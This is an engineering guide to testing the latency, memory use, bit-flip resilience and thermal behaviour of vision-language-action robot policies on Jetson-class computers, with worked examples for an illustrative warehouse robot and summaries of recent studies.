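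Ordinary software is much slower than the prediction. When Xu and colleagues ran π0.5 on the Thor, a call took 318 ms in plain PyTorch. Compiling the model made it 2.5 times faster, and a specialized inference engine made it another 1.8 times faster, bringing the call to about 70 ms. With 4-bit weights it took 44 ms. These tests used two images and ten actions per chunk, a lighter workload than the three images and 50 actions assumed in the prediction for π0. Even so, only the version with 4-bit weights, which reads fewer bytes, was faster than the prediction. A team can use a calculated minimum latency to rule out a design, but not to show that a design is fast enough.

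Optimizing the GPU's work makes delays elsewhere more important. In GR00T N1.7, about a third of the CPU's preparation time went on waking 14 worker threads that had gone idle while the GPU was running. Using one thread avoided this delay. A benchmark of the network alone would not have shown it.

### Timestamps and clocks

On a single computer, a log can use the system's monotonic clock, which never jumps when the computer corrects the time of day. But if the camera, the policy computer and the motor controller each have their own clock, any offset between the clocks causes an error in the measured latency. If the controller's clock is 15 ms behind the camera's, a true latency of 253 ms appears as 238 ms. Setting the clocks once is not enough, because two clocks whose speeds differ by 20 parts per million, an ordinary difference for cheap oscillators, drift apart by 72 ms in an hour. The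 team should synchronize the clocks continuously, log the remaining error and add it to every measured latency.

Another way to measure latency is to record all the events with one external instrument. *Wire-Level Interrupt-to-Decision Latency of On-Sensor MLC versus Host Inference* (2026) connected a logic analyzer, which records voltage changes on several wires, to a Jetson Orin Nano. The analyzer timed three signals with the same clock: the signal from a motion sensor, a pulse that the computer sent when it reached a decision, and the command to a servo motor.

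The team still has to match the external record to the robot's own log. In *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (2026), the computer raised the voltage on a pin just before each inference call and lowered it just after. Each session began with a pulse about ten times longer than any call, and the first short pulse after it corresponded to the first call in the log.

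The dummy should appear at a random time relative to the camera and the policy. On the illustrative robot, the wait for the next image is from 0 to 100 ms, so the average reaction time is about 203 ms and the worst is 253 ms. If an automatic rig always reveals the dummy just before an image, every measured reaction time will be nearly 100 ms shorter than the worst case. With random timing, 59 trials give a 95 percent chance that at least one falls in the worst 5 ms of the cycle.

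### Running the test under load

The first few calls are often slow because the software is still loading code and reserving memory. Xu and colleagues ran 20 warm-up calls before timing. For a safety test, the team should log these calls separately instead of discarding them, since the robot will make them after every restart. A simple precaution is to keep the motors off until warm-up ends.

The clock settings, including the memory clock, have to match the release build. The memory clock determines how fast the chip can read the weights, so fixing only the CPU and GPU clocks is not enough. *Edge-Inference Governors Need Memory-Clock State* (2026) tested two Jetson Orin boards whose memory clock can be locked at four speeds from 204 to 3,199 MHz.

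Every process that will ship should be running during a latency test, including the cameras at full frame rate, the logging and the wireless link, because leaving out even one can change the result. *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson* (2025) found that timing stayed stable as long as there were no more than half as many inference processes as CPU cores. Above that number, the processes began to block and interrupt each other. On a board with six cores, a test with three inference processes could miss a problem that starts with the fourth.

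The team should then add artificial load to the CPU, the GPU and the memory, first separately and then together. Separate tests show which resource causes a delay, and the combined test shows how the delays add up. A CPU stress test alone may miss delays that come from elsewhere. In the logic-analyzer study of the motion sensor, extra CPU load made no significant difference to the computer's response, but extra traffic on the sensor's data bus made it 78 percent slower. The slowdown was only 0.25 ms, too little to matter to most robots, but the same kind of fault on a camera link could cause a much longer delay.

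Reserving a CPU core for the policy does not fully protect it from delays caused by other work. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026) used an isolated core to start inference on a desktop GPU, but background work on the other cores still increased the worst latencies. This did not happen when the GPU started each inference itself, without waiting for the CPU.

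The test images should also vary. When Xu and colleagues ran each model on 24 frames from one episode, latency varied by 12 to 122 percent in the four configurations where the number of generated tokens depends on the scene. If the same were true of the illustrative robot's policy, a test in an empty aisle could miss the slowest calls.

### When outputs stay correct and timing fails

*Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (Swami, 2026) shows why a team has to test timing separately from accuracy. Swami ran MobileNetV2, a small image-classification network, on the GPU and on the CPU of one Jetson Orin Nano and compared the timing of each with a 100 ms deadline. A combined load kept the CPU 75 percent busy and half the memory full while the board wrote to disk and maintained four Bluetooth connections.

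The two versions had very different timing, but both would have passed an accuracy test, because across 107,500 inferences no output probability differed by more than 0.025 from its value without load.

| Load | GPU mean | GPU p99 | CPU mean | CPU p99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 ms | 10.9 ms | 14.5 ms | 18.6 ms |
| CPU 25 percent busy | about 10.6 ms | 10.9 ms | 33.4 ms | 111.4 ms |
| CPU 75 percent busy | about 10.6 ms | 10.9 ms | 73.7 ms | 122.1 ms |
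| Combined | 10.6 ms | 10.9 ms | 104.0 ms | 165.1 ms |

The second row best shows why the tail should be measured. With the CPU only a quarter busy, the CPU version's mean of 33 ms was well below the deadline, but at least one call in 100 missed it. The p99 alone doesn't show how common late calls are. Under the combined load, the CPU version's p99 was 165.1 ms, and about a quarter of its calls took longer than 100 ms.

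The experiment does not show that running on the GPU caused the whole difference, because the two versions also used different inference software and different number formats (16-bit on the GPU, 32-bit on the CPU). In addition, only the GPU timing included image preparation. In *When Correct Outputs Aren't Enough* (2026), an article about the experiment, Swami names hardware isolation as the main cause. The paper makes the more cautious claim that the difference cannot be attributed to isolation alone.

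The combined load also did not compete for the GPU. In a separate test, Swami ran up to four other networks on the GPU and reports that latency did not change, but the paper gives no latency figures for that test. A VLA is thousands of times larger than MobileNetV2 and may share the GPU with other vision software, so a robot maker can't assume that its GPU latency will stay as steady as Swami's did.

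Makers can reserve part of the GPU for each process. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) tested this on Jetson Orin boards by giving each process four of the GPU's processing blocks. It repeated the tests on a larger board because power consumption was a limiting factor on the smaller one. Processes with separate parts of a GPU still share its power supply, so makers have to test them together.

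### Percentiles, the maximum and runs of late calls

A policy called 10 times a second makes 36,000 calls an hour, and 360 of them are slower than the p99. A p99 within the limit is therefore weak evidence of safety for a robot that may meet a person at any time. The team should also report the 99.9th percentile, the maximum, the number of calls over the limit and the total number of calls in the test. The benchmark by Xu and colleagues timed up to 100 calls per model. That is enough to compare typical speeds, which was its purpose, but an estimate of the p99 from so few calls depends almost entirely on the slowest one or two.

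The order of the late calls matters too. Suppose the illustrative robot's policy normally takes 90 ms but sometimes takes 165 ms. If a single slow call comes between normal ones, the worst reaction time is

100 + 33 + 165 + 10 + 20 = 328 ms

This is within the budget. If two slow calls come in a row, the robot also has to wait 165 ms for the next image instead of 100 ms. The reaction time is then 393 ms, and the robot needs 0.643 m to stop but has only 0.60 m.

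Now suppose that 1 percent of calls are slow. If the slow calls occur independently, two in a row happen about 3.6 times an hour. If they come in bursts of ten, perhaps because a backup program starts, that happens about 324 times an hour. The p99 is the same in both cases, so the team has to log every call in order. The log should also include what else the computer was doing, because if bursts always coincide with the same program, the team can remove the cause.

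### How action chunks hide delay

An action chunk keeps the robot moving during a slow call but increases the command age. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu et al., 2026) gives formulas for three ways to run a policy. Let H be the number of actions the robot executes from each chunk, and L the latency in control steps.

- In synchronous execution, the robot stops during each call. The average command age is (H − 1) ÷ 2 + L steps.
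- In lazy asynchronous execution, the next call starts just early enough to finish when the robot needs it. The robot never stops, but it skips the first L actions of each new chunk because their time has passed. The average command age is the same as in synchronous execution.
- In continuous asynchronous execution, each call starts as soon as the last one ends. The robot executes only L actions from each chunk, and the average command age is (3L − 1) ÷ 2 steps.

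The table applies these formulas to 20 control steps a second and H = 5. It also gives the maximum command age, which matters more for safety than the average.

| Latency | Synchronous or lazy, average | Synchronous or lazy, oldest | Continuous, average | Continuous, oldest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 150 ms | 250 ms | 50 ms | 50 ms |
| 100 ms | 200 ms | 300 ms | 125 ms | 150 ms |
| 200 ms | 300 ms | 400 ms | 275 ms | 350 ms |

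Continuous execution greatly reduces command age when calls are short, but barely reduces it when they take 200 ms. It also keeps the GPU busy all the time, which adds heat and leaves less capacity for other software.

Some methods that claim to speed up a policy increase the command age. In *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) let a robot execute more of a chunk when small changes to the policy's random starting numbers barely affect the actions. This saved 25 to 60 percent of the calls to the policy and cut total inference time by a factor of 1.2 to 2.3. But the individual calls did not get faster, and the robot went longer without a new observation.

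It is better to base a longer horizon on the free space around the robot. In *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking*, Huang and Gao (2026) trained a policy to predict how far a simulated rover could drive before it might reach a hazard or an unobserved area. The rover called the policy again after covering that distance. But they also set a minimum distance of 2 m, which takes 2.5 s at the rover's top speed of 0.8 m/s, and the simulated astronauts gave way when the rover came close. In a warehouse, a person could step into the robot's path during those 2.5 s.

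### Experiments with added delay

Researchers add delay on purpose to find out how much a policy tolerates. The best-known tests are of real-time chunking, a method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that freezes the actions that will run while the policy computes new ones. According to *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025), the old plan influences the new actions less and less after the frozen part, and the last part of the chunk is entirely new. The method estimates how long the next call to the policy will take from the longest of several recent calls, so it can't anticipate the first call after a sudden slowdown.

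The method can handle a delay of at most half the chunk, because the frozen part and the new part must both fit into the chunk, and the new part must be at least as long as the delay. With 50 actions at 20 ms each, the limit is 500 ms.

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 on a two-armed robot with six tasks, such as lighting a candle, plugging in a network cable and folding a shirt. A call to the policy took 76 ms without real-time chunking and 97 ms with it, plus 10 to 20 ms for network communication. They then added 100 or 200 ms of delay. The robot completed as much work per minute as before with real-time chunking, but its output fell steadily with synchronous execution as the delay grew. A late policy can also create a new hazard, even with nobody nearby. A third method, which averages overlapping chunks, made the arms oscillate so strongly at both added delays that the robot's protective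 stop triggered.

The good result for real-time chunking applies to smooth work on objects that stay still. At the longest delay, about 320 ms passed between an observation and the first action that used it. That alone would take up nearly all of the illustrative robot's 350 ms budget. No test measured how quickly the robot reacted to a change, and each combination of task, method and delay had only ten trials. According to *React When You Need To* (2026), a later version removes the extra computation by simulating delays during training, so the policy learns to continue from actions that are already fixed.

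Wen and colleagues ran simulated tests with moving objects, using delays of 0 to 250 ms and 200 attempts for each result. When objects were almost still, 200 ms of delay changed the success rate by only a few percentage points. When a plate moved at 0.1 m/s, adding 100 ms of delay cut π0.5's success rate at setting a bowl on it from 71.5 to 40.5 percent. Success at picking up a bowl moving at the same speed fell less, from 86.5 to 74 percent. A policy that passes a test with static objects may therefore fail with the same delay when something moves.

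They separate two causes. Old observations spoil precise movements, because in 200 ms the plate moves 2 cm and the bowl has to land within a zone only 3 cm wide. Pauses spoil movements that have to keep up with an object. Their model treats delay as if it made the object move faster:

speed factor = 1 + a × (added command age ÷ command age without delay) + b × (steps paused ÷ actions executed)

The values of a and b depend on the policy and the task. For π0.5 placing the bowl, they are 0.33 and 0.32. At 200 ms of latency, synchronous execution adds four steps to an average command age of two and pauses for four steps after every five actions. The factor is 1 + 0.33 × 2 + 0.32 × 0.8 = 1.92, so a plate moving at 0.1 m/s is about as hard to hit as one moving at 0.19 m/s without latency. Lazy execution removes the pauses, but this only lowers the factor to 1.66. For pulling open a moving drawer,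 a is close to zero and b is 1.41, so lazy execution eliminates nearly all of the effect of latency.

The model predicted π0.5's success rates with a typical error of 5.7 percentage points but fits other policies less well. With a basket moving at 0.1 m/s and a latency of 200 ms, lazy execution raised π0.5's success rate at dropping an object into the basket from 48.5 to 81.5 percent, but raised GR00T N1.7's only from 30 to 32 percent. A maker therefore has to repeat such tests with its own policy and can't assume that asynchronous execution will make up for a slow chip.

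*Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) describes a practical method. Its model takes about 170 ms per call, and the robot waits after each call until the total reaches 200, 267 or 333 ms. A team could do the same on the illustrative robot, with calls of 120, 143 and 165 ms, to check that stopping fails where the calculation predicts. Because a constant delay does not reproduce bursts, the team should also record the call times on a fully loaded robot and replay that sequence in repeated stopping trials.

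### Can measurement establish a worst case?

Even a long test under heavy load measures only the slowest response that occurred during the test. The worst combination of camera traffic, memory access and background work may never occur in the laboratory. Engineers who build critical systems therefore try to establish a worst-case execution time, an upper bound on how long a program can take on a given processor.

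Static analysis calculates this bound without running the program. It adds up the longest time each step could take, including memory delays, along every path through the code, and takes the largest total. This works well for short programs on simple processors with documented timing. Neural networks are fairly well suited to it in one respect, since many carry out nearly the same operations on every call, but the chips they run on make the analysis difficult. *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism* (2026) points out that GPU hardware is a black box to outsiders, so the analysis has to make pessimistic assumptions. Its method uses better scheduling and analysis to lower the calculated worst case by up to 32.8 percent compared with earlier methods.

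Sharing the GPU between networks makes the bounds even looser. *DARIS* (2025), which presents a scheduler for GPUs, notes that running one network at a time gives predictable timing but wastes capacity, while bounds for several networks running at once become overly conservative. If a safe bound for the illustrative robot's policy were 500 ms, it could not show that the policy meets a budget of 350 ms. DARIS instead predicts each task's time from its longest recent run. This prediction is not a bound, because a later run can take longer, but it suits systems that can tolerate an occasional late result.

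Statistical analysis estimates how likely a response slower than any in the test is. One common approach takes the slowest call in each minute and fits a curve to these maxima. With a Gumbel distribution, a standard choice for maxima, the chance that a minute contains a call slower than t is

1 − exp(−exp(−(t − μ) ÷ β))

where μ is a typical maximum and β describes the spread. If μ were 105 ms and β were 4 ms, the chance of a call over 143 ms would be about 0.000075 per minute, or once in 220 hours of operation. The team could make this estimate from a much shorter test. But it holds only if later minutes resemble those in the test. A hotter chip, a new background program or a busier scene changes the distribution, and the estimate then has no value. The curve also has to fit the slowest calls well, where there are the fewest data.

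Neither method currently gives a bound that is both tight and certain for a VLA on a shared GPU. The maker doesn't need one if the robot detects late commands and handles them safely. Suppose each command carries the capture time of the image it is based on, and the illustrative robot's motor controller brakes as soon as the command it is following is more than 330 ms old. Within 330 ms of a person coming into view, the controller either receives a command based on an image taken since then or brakes. Adding 20 ms for the motors, the robot is braking or acting on such a command within 350 ms, however slow the policy is.

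The safety argument then depends on a short program that compares two times, which engineers can analyze and test far more thoroughly than a VLA. That program is a kind of watchdog, so it has to run on hardware that the policy can't slow down. The clocks also have to agree. If they can differ by 5 ms, the limit has to be 325 ms. The check doesn't catch a wrong command that arrives on time.

Latency tests remain necessary because they show how often the robot will stop without good reason. In normal operation, the controller follows commands up to 233 ms old. One failed call raises this to 333 ms and triggers the brakes. If one call in 36,000 fails, the robot stops about once an hour, which a warehouse might accept. If late calls come in bursts all day, the operators may be tempted to raise the limit or switch the check off.

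This solution works only if braking is safe. A walking robot instead needs a backup balance controller, which has its own deadline. A small balancing network may be simple enough to run on a separate processor with well-documented timing, where static analysis is practical.

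## Testing memory

A policy that passes every latency test can still stop mid-shift because the computer has run out of memory. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of software testing in robotics, found no robotics papers that reported tests of memory management, although software standards list such tests.

### What fills the memory

The CPU and GPU share one pool of memory, so any program can reduce the amount left for the policy. The policy's weights usually take up the most memory. The policy also needs memory for activations and for the context a language model stores to avoid reprocessing earlier tokens. Camera images, navigation maps, and log messages waiting to be written to the drive take up more. The operating system uses some memory, and the hardware reserves some before any program starts. RidgeRun, an embedded-software company, shows a Jetson module that evidently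 has 8 GB but lists a total of 7,546 MB.

Working memory depends on the input, so it needs a separate entry in the memory budget. In *UTOPI* (2026), a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters ran out of memory on a 16 GB Jetson Orin NX, even with 4-bit weights, until the researchers compressed its video input. Policies that remember past observations need still more memory. *MemoryVLA* (2025) uses 16.6 GB, including 0.8 GB for past observations. That share stays small because the model merges similar entries. If it kept them all, its memory use would grow with task length.

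### A budget for the Jetson Orin NX

Suppose the maker of the illustrative robot considers the 16 GB Orin NX for a policy the size of π0.5, setting aside speed. Xie and colleagues, who built TurboVLA, list π0.5 at 3.4 billion parameters and measured 7.7 GiB in use on a desktop graphics card (1 GiB is about 1.07 GB). At two bytes per parameter, the weights take 6.3 GiB of that, and the other 1.4 GiB is working memory. When Nguyen and colleagues ran π0.5 on another desktop card, the program also used 0.7 GiB of CPU memory, which would count toward the same total on a Jetson because its CPU and GPU share memory. The camera buffers hold eight full-HD images from each of three cameras. The remaining figures are assumptions.

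| Item | Normal operation | Reloading the policy during a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Regions reserved by the hardware | 0.7 GiB | 0.7 GiB |
| Operating system without a desktop | 1.3 GiB | 1.3 GiB |
| Policy weights | 6.3 GiB | 6.3 GiB |
| Second copy of the weights | none | 6.3 GiB |
| Policy working memory | 1.4 GiB | not yet allocated |
| Policy program on the CPU | 0.7 GiB | 0.7 GiB |
| Camera buffers | 0.2 GiB | 0.2 GiB |
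| Map | 0.5 GiB | 0.5 GiB |
| Other robot software and logs | 1.0 GiB | 1.0 GiB |
| **Total** | **12.1 GiB** | **17.0 GiB** |
| **Left of 16 GiB** | **3.9 GiB** | **1.0 GiB short** |

The second copy exists because a simple loader reads the whole file into CPU memory and then copies it to GPU memory, which on a Jetson is the same memory. Loading BitVLA, a small VLA, from a 5.6 GiB file temporarily took 11.1 GiB of memory. Nguyen and colleagues cut this to 1.15 GiB by storing the weights more compactly.

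On a cold start, the robot can load the policy before it starts the cameras, the map and the other robot software. The robot then needs 15.3 GiB of memory, which just fits. If the policy crashes later, the reload fails because the other programs are already running, so a test that only covers cold starts would miss the problem. Even a cold start would fail if the graphical desktop were left on, since NVIDIA says it can use up to 865 MB of memory.

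Loading the weights one layer at a time avoids the second copy. It does not help if the robot loads a second policy of this size before releasing the first, because the total then reaches 18.4 GiB. A policy made of several networks can also fail while loading. *Faster-WAM* (2026) reports tests in which an earlier policy, Fast-WAM, ran out of memory on a 24 GiB device because its text encoder was already in memory when its action generator started to load.

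### What happens when memory runs out

The simplest outcome is an allocation failure, in which a program requests memory, receives an error and usually stops. This can happen even when enough memory is free in total, because some allocations need one contiguous block and the free memory may be in smaller pieces. In the NVIDIA forum thread *PyTorch CUDACachingAllocator NVML assertion when sharing CUDA context with llama.cpp*, a user describes running a language model on an 8 GB Jetson for eight hours. Memory use held steady at about 6.9 GB, so there was no leak. But the free contiguous memory had dropped when the model loaded, and only a single 4 MB block remained throughout, so a program that needed a larger block could have failed in the first minute.

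If swapping is on, the operating system frees memory by moving data to the drive, so a memory shortage causes delays. The illustrative robot can tolerate one isolated delay of up to 97 ms within its 350 ms budget. A drive that reads 1 GB/s takes 97 ms to read back 97 MB, and longer if the data are scattered. Jetson AI Lab's *RAM Optimization* advises adding swap space for large models, which is reasonable during development but unsuitable for a robot with deadlines.

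Planned swapping, by contrast, has predictable timing. *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Roh, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes software that runs driving models needing 20 to 60 GB on graphics cards with 12 to 16 GB. The software fetches each layer while the previous one is running, and it predicts performance to within 1.3 percent. It keeps the other layers in separate CPU memory, which a Jetson does not have.

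When Linux cannot free enough memory any other way, it ends a process. It selects the process mainly by memory use, so it often ends the policy. The servos then hold their last target unless something else stops the robot. Linux may also end a smaller program, such as the one that passes stop commands to the motors.

Several precautions reduce these risks:

- **Allocate at the start.** Each program should claim its largest buffers before the motors are on, and write to them, because Linux may grant memory that it supplies only on first use.
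- **Cap each process.** With a cap, a leaking map program fails alone instead of taking the policy's memory. The team has to check whether the cap counts GPU allocations.
- **Forbid swapping.** The release build should have swap turned off and should lock time-critical programs in memory.
- **Protect the safety process.** It should lock its memory at startup and be exempt from being ended by Linux. A separate processor with its own memory is safer still.
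- **Limit queues.** In tests for *ros2probe* (2026), a tool that records messages between robot programs, a Raspberry Pi's memory card could not keep up and the waiting messages piled up in memory. A queue of fixed length would drop some of them instead.

### Measuring the peak

The team records memory use before the robot's software starts. Seeed Studio's *JetPack 7.2 Memory Optimization* suggests noting the total, available, swap and continuous memory. The team then runs the robot in every mode, including startup, each task, map building, model switching, log upload and software updates, and records the peak in each. A tool that samples once a second can miss a peak that lasts 200 ms, so the log should also include the peaks that the operating system and inference engine record.

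When the CPU and GPU share memory, the usual reading for a single process can be far too low. When Nguyen and colleagues ran BitVLA on an 8 GB Jetson, the process reading peaked at 2,199 MiB, while system-wide use peaked at 6,504 MiB, 4,533 MiB above its starting level. The process reading leaves out some GPU allocations, and the system reading includes other programs that ran during the test, so neither gives the policy's exact use. The system reading is the appropriate one for a safety limit. RidgeRun describes a separate list of GPU driver allocations, which can help find what the process reading omits.

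A low "free" memory reading can be a false alarm. Linux uses idle memory to cache files, so free memory may be close to zero on a healthy robot. "Available" memory is a better guide because it includes the cache that Linux can give up.

Published figures for a model's memory use are only a starting point. For π0, Nguyen and colleagues report 5.4 GiB of GPU memory, *Faster-WAM* reports 6.4 GiB, and Xie and colleagues report 7.2 GiB. The researchers used different software and settings, and they counted different things. Even within *Faster-WAM*, the figure for π0 includes loading and compilation, whereas the figures for models that run in PyTorch cover only the calls after warm-up.

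### Soak tests and leaks

A leak is memory that a program keeps after it has finished with it. To find one, the team runs the complete robot under realistic load for many hours and fits a growth rate to the readings. The Theil–Sen method takes the median slope over all pairs of readings:

growth rate = median of (M_j − M_i) ÷ (t_j − t_i)

Here M is memory use and t is time. A few brief peaks can tilt an ordinary fitted line but hardly affect the median.

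Suppose the illustrative robot has 4,000 MB free after startup, and the team wants to keep 1,000 MB free for reloads and brief peaks. In a soak test, memory use grows by 150 MB an hour, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 110 to 210 MB. At the upper rate, an eight-hour shift uses 1,680 MB and leaves 2,320 MB, which passes. Two shifts without a restart use 3,360 MB and leave 640 MB, which fails. Even at the central estimate, a robot that is never restarted runs out of memory in under 27 hours. The maker can fix the leak, or require a restart between shifts and record this as a deployment assumption.

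Cotroneo and Cukic (2026), in *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems*, ran six language-model servers in a data center for 36 hours each and found that all of them leaked memory, at rates from 1.8 to 157 KB an hour. Those rates would not matter on a robot, since the fastest adds up to 2.5 MB in 16 hours, but the patterns of memory growth matter when designing a test. One server's memory stayed level for long periods and then jumped by several megabytes, so a short test could have found no growth. Another's memory rose for a few hours and then nearly stopped growing, so a short test would have overestimated the leak. Latency barely changed, so the leaks would not have shown up in a latency log. One server leaked faster under light load than at full load, so a soak test should include idle periods.

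They also corrected for each memory reading being almost identical to the one before. Treating thousands of such readings as independent greatly overstates the certainty of a test's results. They ran each configuration only once, so the exact rates could differ in another run.

### Filling memory and repeating reloads

Soak tests show whether the robot is likely to run out of memory. The team needs a separate test to see what the robot does when that happens. In this test, a program takes up memory in small steps while the robot moves in an area without people. The team records which process fails first, how latency changes before that, and whether the robot reaches a safe state. The illustrative robot should brake once its commands are more than 330 ms old. The team should repeat the test with GPU memory, and with a drive that is full or slow.

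The team then restarts the policy and reloads each model many times while everything else is running. By the earlier rule, 59 successful reloads support a claim that at most 5 percent fail, but only if the reloads are independent. Each reload may break the free memory into smaller pieces, so the team should also log the largest free block after every reload and check whether it shrinks over time.

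### Corrupted memory

Radiation or a weak memory cell can also flip a single bit, and the effect depends on which bit flips. In the BF16 format, one bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent and seven hold the fraction. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) reports that flipping a fraction bit changes a value by at most half its size, but flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38. An error in an activation affects one call to the policy, whereas an error in a weight affects every call until the program reloads the weights.

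Ko and colleagues flipped top exponent bits at random in a language model with 1 billion parameters. With an average of 1.5 flips per trial, accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing in 10 of 100 trials. With an average of 0.15 flips, this happened in 1 of 100 trials. Only about 14 of those 100 trials would have contained a flip, so roughly one flip in 14 was enough to cause this drop.

Integer formats are more robust to bit flips because no single flip can produce an enormous value. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) ranks quantized integers as best at recovering from flips in language models, followed by FP16, 32-bit numbers and BF16. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast in robot policies in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*. OpenVLA succeeded in 88 percent of simulated episodes before 300 random flips in its 8-bit weights and 80 percent after, a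 difference of about four episodes in 50. In BF16, ten or more random flips made a related policy output invalid numbers. Random flips do not represent sabotage, because an attacker can disable some policies with a few chosen flips. Protecting the most sensitive 5 percent of the weights made this much harder.

How well a network tolerates errors also depends on its role. In *CREATE*, Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026) injected calculation errors into an agent that plays Minecraft. Its success rate collapsed when about 2 in 100 million bits were wrong in the language model that plans the task, but the network that chooses each action tolerated about 1 in 10,000. The planner runs rarely, so one bad plan misdirects many steps, whereas the action network can correct itself at the next step. These results measure task success, not safety, and a robot arm can hurt someone in a single step. The study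 also found that setting impossibly large calculation results to zero removed much of the errors' effect.

### Error-correcting memory and checksums

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits that reveal errors. Ko and colleagues describe a common design with 16 check bits for every 256 data bits, which corrects any single flipped bit and detects any two. They cite a fleet of 100,000 servers that averaged 0.07 errors per memory device per month. At that rate, 1,000 robots with one device each would have about 70 errors a month. The estimate is rough because robots use different memory and a few faulty chips may account for much of that average. Not every robot computer has ECC, so the release record should state whether the memory has it and whether it is turned on.

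ECC does not protect the calculation itself. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) reports a proton-beam test of Google's TPU, an AI chip, that produced wrong data without any ECC warning. It attributes most of these errors to the chip's logic and internal memory.

A watchdog can miss these errors too. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a small image classifier in a proton beam, on a board without ECC. In one block of 100 images, the first 61 answers were correct and the next 39 were all "bird", although no image showed a bird. The answers arrived at the normal pace, the process was still running, and the system log showed nothing unusual. Neither did a memory test, but it covered only 0.5 percent of the memory. The wrong answers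 continued until a scheduled reload. A beam causes far more faults than ordinary use, so the experiment does not show how often this would happen on a robot. But if a robot called its policy 10 times a second, 39 wrong commands would last 3.9 seconds, and a check of command age would accept them all.

A checksum of the weights in memory can detect lasting corruption that a check of the file at startup would miss. Reading all 6.8 GB at once would take 25 ms at the Jetson Thor's 273 GB/s, so it is better to spread the check over many calls. If the illustrative robot checks one hundredth of the weights after each call, this adds at least 0.25 ms per call and covers all of them every ten seconds. The robot can drive 10 m with a corrupted policy in that time, so it still needs ECC.

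Activations change with every call, so they have no fixed checksum. The robot can instead check that outputs are valid numbers within expected limits, and replay a recorded input with a known answer whenever it is standing still. The replay would probably have caught the repeated "bird".

To test these defences, the team flips bits in a copy of the release build connected to a simulator and counts how many flips each check detects. It also records whether the robot still stops for a person. The test should include multi-bit flips as well as single-bit ones. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), which simulated faults inside a GPU's circuits, found that single-bit flips made up a minority of the bit-flip errors.

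## Testing power and heat

Nearly all the power that a chip draws turns into heat. If the heat escapes too slowly, the chip throttles and the policy's commands arrive later. A robot can therefore pass a ten-minute latency test in an air-conditioned laboratory and fail in its second hour in a hot warehouse. The power supply can also delay commands, because many chips cut their clock speeds when they draw too much current and restart if the voltage falls too low.

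### From power to temperature

The simplest thermal model treats the chip and its cooling as a single body. At constant power, its temperature settles at

final temperature = air temperature + thermal resistance × power

The thermal resistance is the number of degrees the chip warms for each watt. When the power changes, the temperature approaches its new final value exponentially:

T(t) = T_final − (T_final − T_start) × e^(−t/τ)

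The time constant τ is the time the chip takes to cover 63 percent of the gap.

Suppose the air is at 45 °C, the thermal resistance is 2.0 °C/W, τ is 30 s, and the chip throttles at 90 °C. An idle chip drawing 5 W settles at 55 °C. When the policy starts and power rises to 25 W, the final temperature becomes 45 + 2.0 × 25 = 95 °C. The chip reaches the limit after

30 × ln(40 ÷ 5) = 62 s

In 35 °C air, the same chip settles at 85 °C and never throttles, however long the test lasts. It throttles only when the air is above 40 °C, so longer tests at room temperature would not reveal the problem.

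The air temperature that matters is the temperature around the heat sink, which can be much higher than the room's. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Influence of environment temperature in Jetson Nano performance*, a user reports measurements for a small Jetson in a closed box. Indoors, at 23 to 24 °C, the air in the box settled at 35 °C with the computer drawing 4.0 W, a rise of nearly 3 °C per watt. Outdoors, at 20 to 25 °C, the computer drew 4.6 W. At the same rate, the air in the box should have reached 33 to 38 °C, but it reached 40 to 44 °C, probably because sunlight also heated the box.

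A chip also draws more power when it is hot, because it leaks more current. Ahmadi found that air temperature changed the power consumption of an older Jetson TX2 by about 20 percent on average, and by up to 40 percent for some programs. If the chip in the example drew 20 percent more power when hot, it would settle at 95 °C instead of 85 °C in 35 °C air, and would throttle.

The workload also affects how easily heat leaves the chip. NVIDIA's *Jetson AGX Orin Series Thermal Design Guide* (2022) divides the thermal resistance into two parts, one from the chip to the metal plate on top of the module and one from the plate to the air. For work spread across the 64 GB module, the first part is 0.36 °C/W. At 50 W in 50 °C air, a heat sink of 0.58 °C/W would keep the chip at a calculated 97 °C, just below the 99 °C at which software starts to throttle it. For work concentrated in a small area of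 the chip, the first part is 0.77 °C/W. With the same power and heat sink, the calculated temperature is 117.5 °C, so the chip would have to throttle. A team looking for the worst task should therefore compare chip temperatures as well as power.

### What throttling does over time

A throttled chip draws less power, so it cools, returns to full speed and heats up again. Suppose throttling cuts the power in the example from 25 to 15 W until the chip has cooled to 85 °C. In 45 °C air, cooling from 90 to 85 °C takes 12 s and heating back up takes 21 s, so the chip is slow for 12 s in every 33 s. In 55 °C air, the throttled chip's temperature approaches 55 + 2.0 × 15 = 85 °C but does not drop below it, so the chip stays slow.

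These values come from *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat* (Roy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study that simulated two-minute missions in which a robot chose one of four versions of an object detector for each camera frame, from large and slow to small and fast. A robot that always used the large detector at 55 °C missed 88 percent of its deadlines and went 91 s without an on-time detection. The gap was this long because the simulated chip reached 90 °C after 29 s and stayed throttled for the rest of the mission, so a longer mission would have had a longer gap.

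Heat explains only part of the 88 percent, because Roy and colleagues set the deadline at the large detector's median latency, so the detector missed about half its deadlines even in cool air. They also chose the thermal parameters themselves, to represent a sealed enclosure in the sun. Their only hardware check was to heat an Apple M5 laptop chip, whose temperature matched the one-body model to within 1 °C. The laptop never throttled, so the check supports the heating part of the simulation but not the slowdown.

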